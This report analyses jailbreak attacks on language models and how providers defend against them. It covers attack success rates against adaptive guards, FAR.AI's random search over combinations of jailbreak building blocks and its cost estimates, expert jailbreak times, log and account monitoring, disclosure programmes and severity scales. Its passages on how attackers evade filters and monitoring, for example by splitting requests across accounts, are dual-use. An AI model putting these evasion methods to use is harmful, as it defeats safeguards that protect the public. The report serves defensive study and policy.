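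The table compares this system with the best of four fixed guards in each test. Only two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, were built for jailbreaks.

| Target | Attacker | No defence | Best fixed guard | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
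| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the learning guard reversed most of the attackers' gains from adapting, and its ASR was less than a quarter of the best fixed guard's. Its advantage was much smaller on the other two models, which were harder to jailbreak, so learning from failures seems to help most when there are many of them. In three of the four tests on those two models, SafeHarbor's ASR was within four percentage points of the learning guard's.

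Le and colleagues also tested their system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by adding its parts one at a time. Storing successful attacks and showing the model similar ones reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR from 98% to 42%. Turning those records into rules reduced it to 28%, and grouping the rules under general ones reduced it to 18%. X-Teaming's ASR also fell with each addition. As in RapidResponseBench, records of attacks gave some protection, but less than descriptions of what similar attacks share.

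Another experiment tested how much protection came from the first examples. X-Teaming worked through a series of requests against GLM-5.2 and succeeded on 23.4% of them with no defence. It succeeded on 13.4% when the guard stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and on 9.4% when the guard kept adding them. Rules from the early attacks therefore accounted for 10 of the 14 percentage points of reduction, even though the attacker kept adapting to them. This is stronger evidence for blocking by example than the results from RapidResponseBench, which used fixed variants, but it comes from a single run of requests.

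The protection starts only after some attacks have succeeded. In a run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on ten, mostly near the beginning, before the guard had many rules. This suits a provider that can tolerate some early failures. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response in general works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs long access to do serious harm, and that it may be inadequate when a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

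The guard also depends on its judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the system writes no rule and the same attack can succeed again. An attack that misleads the model about what it is being asked to do might also mislead a judge that runs on the same model. Le and colleagues did not test a different judge.

### Attacks with a new mechanism

In all these tests, the defence had examples from the attack it later faced. The learning guard began each set of tests with no rules and faced one attacker at a time, so the results don't show whether rules learned from AutoDAN-Turbo would stop X-Teaming. Le and colleagues expect their system to do worse on attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures, because it may have no suitable rule or may fail to find one that exists.

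Some studies test defences on kinds of attack that were missing from the training data. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) did this with a small model trained to recognise the basic manipulations that make up a jailbreak. Training on manipulations from ReNeLLM and from an attack that uses program code gave good protection against other kinds, while training on those from PAIR and FlipAttack gave less. How well a block works against other attacks may therefore depend on which attack the provider catches first. PAIR's variety might explain why its examples were less useful, but variety can't explain the result for FlipAttack, which follows a very regular method.

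*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism, which controls how the model relates the words in a text to one another. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its training data contained harmful requests in plain words and no jailbreaks. Adding jailbreak templates written by people and computer-generated strings of gibberish raised the average only to 96.6%. On this evidence, a provider would hardly need examples of a jailbreak to block it, as people who think filters should look for the harm would expect.

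But a template or a string of gibberish usually leaves the harmful request in ordinary words, so a defence that has learned to recognise the request can still detect it. Ciphers, code words and tasks split into innocent parts are harder tests because they change or remove the request itself. The Amazon researchers' prompts are harder still because they contained only a request to repair some code. Training on plainly harmful requests would not have taught a filter to block those prompts, and Anthropic built its classifier for the technique only after someone had reported it.

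## How many working jailbreaks remain, and what does a new one cost?

An attacker who loses a jailbreak to a new filter can look for another, so lasting access depends on the cost of a replacement and how quickly the provider blocks each jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs C to find and works for L uses before the provider blocks it, the search adds C/L to the cost of each use. If the provider has a 1% chance of noticing each use and blocks the jailbreak as soon as it notices, L is about 100. A jailbreak that costs $58 to find then adds 58 cents per use, and one that costs $14,200 adds $142.

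Both prices come from a test that the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published in July 2026. The lower price is for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The higher price is a minimum for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since the testers found no reliable jailbreak for either.

### Random combinations of public techniques

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the rest are additions. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

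The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if its ASR was above 75% in at least one domain. Running every combination on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team began with eight requests per domain. They tried combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and ran those that again worked on at least half on the full 72. This saves money and loses few good jailbreaks, since one with an ASR of 80% has a 99% chance of passing the first round.

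Timm and colleagues also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of the 360 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. With baselines this low, an ASR above 75% must come almost entirely from the jailbreak, unlike in many earlier tests.

The automatic judge counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied, addressed the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those average error rates, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured ASR of 75%. The judge may miss fewer of the successes that the best jailbreaks produce, but the counts are probably still too low.

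| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If the results from the random draws hold for the whole pool, about six million combinations work on Grok 4.5 and nearly two million on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are rough because the team spread its draws evenly over the 23 blocks that carry the request, which made some combinations more likely to be drawn than others. Even so, no provider could block millions of combinations one at a time.

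Biology was the exception. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. Before the model began to answer, Grok blocked at least 81% of plain biology requests and Gemini at least 97%, while Gemini blocked almost none in the other four domains. This suggests that the biology filters were a major reason the search failed. GPT-5.6 Sol also blocked few plain requests about chemicals or explosives at that stage, yet no universal jailbreak succeeded, so its other safeguards must have stopped the attempts.

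The zero for biology is less certain than the others because the judge missed a third of the real successes there. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would have a measured ASR of about 67%, below the threshold. Ten of the expert's combinations still reached the threshold on the older Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5, which had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

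### The price of one jailbreak

FAR.AI calculates its headline prices by dividing the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. The prices are about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that the two searches cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also gives a price of $24 for cyber requests on Grok alone. The count behind the $58 figure includes jailbreaks that were universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology, although the paper describes $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain.

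The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing accounts that the provider closes.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop at the first that works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests to be confident that they are reliable. The expected cost is

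price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried per success × redundancy factor.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks they contain between them, leaving out any block that every jailbreak has. If two jailbreaks share two blocks and each has one of its own, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. In the simplest case, n equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap with each other by the same amount ρ, and they count as

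n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

distinct ones. Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 count as 1.8, which makes the estimated price 5.5 times as high. With an overlap of 0.1, they count as 5.3, and the price not quite doubles.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

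Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, but after the corrections it is the most expensive of the four domains with a finite price. Many of its cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies of each other, and they may also have cleared the 75% bar only narrowly. Either would raise the corrected price.

The redundancy factor arguably belongs in the cost of a replacement jailbreak rather than a first one. If 63 in 1,000 combinations work, a randomly chosen one has a 6.3% chance of success, however similar the 63 are. Their similarity matters only once the provider blocks whole families of combinations.

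Suppose Grok's 63 jailbreaks fall into five families of equal size, and each block removes one family. The average price of the next jailbreak rises from $58 to $73, then to $97, $145 and $290. After the fifth block, no jailbreaks remain in the pool. The price stays low for most of the repair work, so a provider that has blocked four of the five families may see little benefit. If each block removes only one combination, the price hardly changes.

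A cheap jailbreak may also produce poor answers. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes two earlier results on accuracy, which differ. Nikolić, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured accuracy losses of up to 92% when they jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics, while Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, concludes that providers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less accurate.

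### What a search that finds nothing can rule out

None of the 1,000 random combinations tested was a working jailbreak, but the pool of 10^8 combinations could still contain many. If a share p of the pool works, 1,000 independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of combinations work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At that limit, the pool would contain 300,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker drawing at random would need about 330 draws on average to find one.

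The limit is much looser for any one kind of combination. Each of the 23 request-carrying blocks appeared in about 43 random draws. With no successes in 43 draws, the true success rate among combinations built on a given block could still be almost 7%.

On Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations were about 12 and 26 times as likely to work as random ones. If the expert had the same advantage on the two stronger models, the expert's 500 failures would lower the limit to between 0.02% and 0.05%, or 20,000 to 50,000 combinations. Nobody can check that assumption, because no combination tried on those models worked.

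FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200 rests on similar reasoning. The cost formula divides by the number of successes, so when a search finds none, Timm and colleagues use about three, the most that is compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The result is a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. This minimum is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the search and cannot show which is hardest to jailbreak.

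The $14,200 minimum for the strong models comes from the same formula as the corrected prices, so it should be compared with those. It is about 140 times the corrected price of a chemical jailbreak on Grok, but only about 24 times that of a cyber jailbreak on Gemini.

These results do not cover attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks because adaptive ones cost too much to run on so many requests, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work particularly well on the strongest models. This limit can matter a lot. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, in the week of 29 June 2026. Earlier that year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.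 OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected service, although AISI could not confirm that the final version of the safeguards worked.

FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably get usable help in the five domains. A model that fails is weak against attacks that other developers already stop, but a model can pass and still be vulnerable.

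To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters that scan the model's private reasoning. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that even a jailbroken model usually spells out the harmful task in that reasoning. Timm and colleagues also advise developers to turn each jailbreak they find into a template for later tests, so that a fix covers more than the original wording.

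### How different the jailbreaks are

Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts in wide circulation. They did not test this assumption by trying the original texts, but it is supported by the fact that DAN and AIM fail on newer models. The adapted versions worked on Grok and Gemini, which suggests that a jailbreak's mechanism often still works after its text is patched.

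Some of the evidence points to the 385 jailbreaks for Grok representing only a few separate weaknesses. The expert relied heavily on a small set of blocks that raised the success rate, and left out blocks that had no effect or lowered it. The expert's jailbreaks also worked across three or more domains much more often than the random ones did, which suggests that many of the expert's jailbreaks exploited a general weakness in how the model refuses.

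The two searches also did well on the same pairs of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairs by ASR, once for the expert's combinations and once for the random ones. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that expertise strengthened attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found, but did not uncover new kinds.

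That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares domains, and a domain with poor filters would be easy for both searches even if many unrelated attacks worked there. Five of the ten pairs are for Grok and five for Gemini, so some of the agreement may arise because Grok is easier to jailbreak than Gemini.

The spread of the expert's combinations also suggests that the jailbreaks vary somewhat. The expert had to divide the 500 combinations evenly among the 23 request-carrying blocks, or about 22 for each, so Grok's 385 successes must involve at least 18 of those blocks and Gemini's 231 at least 11. The jailbreaks are more likely to share the few additions that the expert used repeatedly. A provider that made those additions ineffective might stop many jailbreaks at once, but only if the jailbreaks depend on them. Timm and colleagues measured how much each block raised the average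 success rate, but they didn't measure how many universal jailbreaks would still work without it.

A direct test would be to retrain a filter on a few of the 385 and run the rest again, as Peng and colleagues did with six attacks. Until someone does this, the count measures how easy Grok was to jailbreak in July, but not how much work repairing it would take.

### Hours of expert work

A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so random search is a poor model of one. AISI measures how long its own experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. It defines the term more strictly than FAR.AI does, because the answers must also be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, on 18 December 2025 (the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). By then it had found a universal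 jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that tests AI models by attacking them, gave further figures from the same programme in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes (older) | over 7 hours (newer) |
| The same model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biology) |
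| Recent models from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows what happens when a provider has dealt with the public attacks. A public jailbreak worked on the older model, so the experts only had to find and apply it. They had to invent one for the newer model, which took about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Davies calls expert time a rough metric. It depends on who the experts are, and it leaves out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused. Better software could reduce the expert hours needed even if the safeguards stayed the same.

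Expert time can still be much cheaper than random search. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum cost for the strong models. But the two figures come from different models, and safeguards improved between the tests.

Later evidence on expert time is scattered. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber requests, so it can't be added to the biology series. After the July test, Gleave estimated in an interview that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI or Anthropic. That is much longer than the seven hours of 2025, but it doesn't come from a timed test. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no second Trends Report that would settle the question.

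The rise in expert time seems to come from investment in safeguards. In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Providers now also search extensively for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using computing power equivalent to running one A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. Such searches tend to find the easiest jailbreaks first, so if the provider fixes those, the ones left for outsiders are harder to find.

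OpenAI's later models seem to resist jailbreaks better, but the published figures don't show how much a new jailbreak costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, so if the 59% was measured without Sol's filters, the filters probably stopped many attacks that the model would have answered.

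In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the security company Gray Swan's tests of AI models, put the chance that a single attempt at a chemical-weapons jailbreak succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second, though one success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

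Attackers can also switch services, so if several models can give the same help, what matters is the cost of jailbreaking the cheapest one. In July 2026, that cost was $102 for chemical requests among the four models FAR.AI tested, however strong Fable 5 was. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be cheaper still. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The jailbreak then keeps working, because the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer.

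## Do providers learn of a jailbreak in time?

A provider can change a model on its own servers at any time, but it has no reason to change it in response to a jailbreak until somebody recognises the jailbreak. The automatic checks have already missed it, so the provider has to learn of it from a later review of the logs, a pattern in an account's requests, an outside report, a public post or a warning from another company.

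### Searching the logs

To find jailbreaks in old conversations, the provider needs a slower and more thorough check than the original filter, such as having a person or a large model read the whole conversation. Running the same filter again would find little, because a working jailbreak has already passed it once. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside the safeguards that block requests.

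Staff can read only a tiny share of the conversations on a large service. If they read a random fraction f of conversations and recognise a jailbreak with probability d when they see one, they catch each use with probability f × d. Staff who read one conversation in 10,000 and recognise half of the jailbreaks they see will catch one in every 20,000 uses. On average, they would first catch a template that people use 1,000 times a day after about 20 days, and one that a single person uses five times a week after about 77 years.

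A slow classifier can improve these odds by choosing which conversations staff read. If it picks out a tenth of those that contain the jailbreak and staff read all of them, they need only 20 uses on average, or four weeks for the person with the private template. But the classifier may miss an answer in an agreed code or a request to repair some software, because these can look as innocent in the logs as they did when the filter checked them.

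### Many requests from one account

Blocked requests that are weak evidence individually can together be strong evidence about an account. A user who sends 200 harmless requests a week to a service that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them will have one blocked per week on average. If the blocks were independent, ten or more would occur in the same week about once in 11 million weeks. A user with ten blocks in a week is therefore probably doing something unusual, though it may be legitimate work such as virology.

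Searching for a jailbreak on a live service produces many similar requests. At the 1.8% success rate that Timm and colleagues measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a random search would need about 56 combinations to find a universal jailbreak. Trying each combination on eight harmful requests takes about 440 requests, many of which the service would refuse. Automated methods that refine a prompt using only the service's replies, such as the one described in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), also send many similar requests. A provider that groups these requests can find the attacker before the search succeeds, while one that looks for successful jailbreaks can only do so afterwards.

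An attacker who spreads the 440 requests over 50 accounts leaves about nine in each, so the provider also has to link the accounts. Searching for a jailbreak on a private copy of an open model leaves nothing in the provider's logs. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. The provider then sees only the attacker's last few requests, which may all succeed.

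Closing an account stops its owner for a while, but the jailbreak keeps working for everyone else who has it. To stop them too, the provider has to change its filters, and the account's history can supply examples of failed and successful prompts to work from. OpenAI's staff review flagged accounts, but it is unclear how long providers take to fix a jailbreak after an account is flagged. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly companies respond.

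### Popularity and secrecy

Each new user of a jailbreak gives the provider more chances to notice it, and may pass the prompt to someone who reports or posts it. If each person who has the prompt has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others, one person has an 89% chance of keeping it secret for a year. Fifty people have a 0.2% chance, and the first leak will come after about two and a half months on average.

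An attacker who sells a jailbreak to hundreds of customers should therefore expect providers to block it, but one who needs it for a single project can keep it private. Organised groups can also share methods internally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such a group has no reason to tell a provider what works.

Secrecy gave the jailbreak prompts of 2023 only a weak advantage. The version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the popular prompts also resisted most of the little-known ones. Keeping a prompt secret helps little if it closely resembles a well-known one.

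Publicizing a jailbreak shortens the time it works only if the provider acts on the information. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

### Reporting a jailbreak

People who look for jailbreaks professionally or as a hobby can find ones that criminals have not yet used. They can also explain how a jailbreak works, which the provider would otherwise have to infer from its logs. Whether their findings reach the provider depends on the programmes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare.

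| Company and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; finder and company agree when to publish |
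| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method, no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Automated reply to a report in October 2025 |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | |

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they find, and it can attract skilled people to a hard problem. But some programmes run for only a month or two and cover one product or kind of attack, so they miss what people find at other times or on other subjects. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Someone who reports a jailbreak may not qualify for such a reward, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that ordinary security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

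Barton-Cooper made the October 2025 report in the table. He emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave, who knows people at several developers, gets more of a response. The developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide on their own when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act.

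Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. That motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it kept SpaceXAI from answering, and it is also possible that nobody read the inbox.

Confidentiality agreements are meant to stop criminals from using a jailbreak before the provider repairs it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers private. They object to agreements that forbid researchers from describing a jailbreak even in general terms after the repair, or that leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on X instead. Others may stay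 silent, partly because testing for harmful answers breaks the providers' usage rules and legal protection for security research may not cover such testing.

Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' results support this for several known attacks, but a provider cannot count on a few examples being enough for every new mechanism.

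For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, warn every affected company at once, give them a limited time to fix it and then let the finder publish. It would also publish how long each fix took, so outsiders could compare providers. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT centre. Companies still decide whether to engage with those reports.

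### Warnings between companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. Suppose a jailbreak works on six companies' models, and each company would take six months on average to discover it alone. If discoveries are independent and equally likely at any time, the first company will find it after one month on average and the last after nearly 15 months. If the first company warns the others at once, all six can start repairs after about a month.

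The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement lets them share jailbreaks, signs of attackers and information about dangerous capabilities, and use what they receive for safety and security, for example to improve filters or monitoring. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. But the update gives neither the number of jailbreaks nor the delay between finding one and sharing it, so sharing could take days or months.

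Sharing also has gaps because SpaceXAI and DeepSeek do not belong to the Forum, although it plans to test sharing with other frontier companies. Even members may withhold information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists fear of regulators, competitors and lawsuits as reasons. It advises governments against letting a voluntary warning trigger a formal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also notes that an organisation able to receive reports may lack the staff and procedures to act on them.

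### Public claims and withheld prompts

A public post can reach the provider on the day its author finds a jailbreak, but it reaches attackers at the same time. The provider's critics also see it, which gives the provider a reason to investigate quickly. However, the author may exaggerate, and outsiders often cannot tell.

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated", and posted screenshots of its answers on subjects such as chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some came from another model and the rest contained only general public information. It acknowledged that users can coax a model to continue after it refuses, but said that its strongest protections, which are separate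 classifiers, had held. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous help.

Here a public claim prompted Anthropic to search its logs, and such a search is much easier when the provider knows what to look for. Outsiders can't easily check either side's account, though, because a screenshot does not prove which model wrote an answer and only Anthropic can search its own logs.

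A claim is even harder to assess when its author withholds the prompt, because nobody else can repeat the attack, judge whether the answers were useful or try a repair. Withholding a dangerous prompt is responsible, but someone with an unreliable jailbreak, or none, would also have to refuse to share a prompt. If the author adds that no patch is possible, that deserves particular doubt, because they would have to know what every possible retraining of the filters could achieve. Still, a jailbreak that relies on an ability the model needs for ordinary work may take a long time to fix without blocking that work.

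A third party that both sides trust could settle such a dispute by testing the prompt in confidence. CNAS, an American think tank, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency do this for the US government. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, assess the danger and decide what to make public.

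### Which jailbreak to fix first

A provider that receives several reports has to decide which to deal with first. Quartz (2026) reports that after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws.

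Anthropic's draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Adds little to tools that attackers already have |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes little skill to turn into a working attack | Takes much effort and skill with language models |
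| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Scoring starts with capability gain and stops if there is none. The same answer can therefore receive a lower severity rating over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, finding it would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner can detect it, so the jailbreak would be rated informational.

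Otherwise, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous answer, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the risk materially worse.

A jailbreak can score high on breadth and low on discoverability, or the reverse. The next table compares two invented jailbreaks, assuming that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

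| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, known to one trusted reporter | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Narrow, posted in public | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

By this sum, the narrow jailbreak is slightly more urgent, which makes sense if only the reporter knows the broad one. If the broad jailbreak's text then leaks, its sum rises to 13, and the provider will have lost time by waiting. Its low score for discoverability is also partly a guess, because a provider cannot know whether somebody else found the same jailbreak and kept quiet. The difficulty of the repair matters too, since blocking a public text takes so little time that the provider can do it without delaying work on the broader weakness.

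The scale proposed by CNAS also has four axes: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain it, and depth, which is whether it keeps working beyond a single exchange, in a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. CNAS also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a finished prompt, which more people can use but is easier to block.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, which grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would let two companies compare the same jailbreak, but it would not remove the conflict of interest that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Companies would still grade reports about their own products and damage their reputations by admitting to a serious jailbreak. Anthropic's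 rule against lowering a level helps only if somebody reliable sets the four scores, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert.

### When one answer is enough

Even a fast repair does not stop someone who gets all ten answers they need in one afternoon. It can do more against people whose questions arise as they work. Someone following instructions in a laboratory will run into problems that the first ten answers did not cover, so blocking the jailbreak in the second week may still stop the project.

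The number of uses before the repair matters as well as the time. If each use independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving somebody an answer that leads to a disaster, 100 uses carry a risk of about 1%, and the 30,100 uses of a popular template during a 30-day delay carry a risk of about 95%. So a popular jailbreak may do more harm than an obscure one even if it is repaired quickly. However, assuming equal risk per use probably understates the risk from secret jailbreaks, because people who guard one carefully are more likely to have a plan for it.

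After a service gives a dangerous answer, the provider can still use its logs to find out who received it. If the answer reveals a flaw in widely used software, the provider can also warn the software's maintainers, and CNAS suggests that governments help protect the systems most likely to be attacked. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching software. When a jailbreak could produce dangerous answers about pathogens, the provider therefore has to block the first attempt, before it has any example of the jailbreak to learn from.

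## How many legitimate requests does blocking cost?

A provider that wants to block the first use of an unknown jailbreak has to block some prompts it is unsure about. Blocking every message would stop every jailbreak, but nobody would use the service. The dispute over recognisable and varied attacks therefore depends on how many of each a provider can stop without blocking more legitimate requests than its users will tolerate.

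### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a service receives a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 is an attack. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and blocks 0.1% of legitimate messages.

| | Messages | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Legitimate | 999,990,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Under 1% of the blocks are correct. The numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever attacks are rare. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, r the share of attacks that the filter catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

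πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Catching every attack would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one in every 105,000 legitimate messages.

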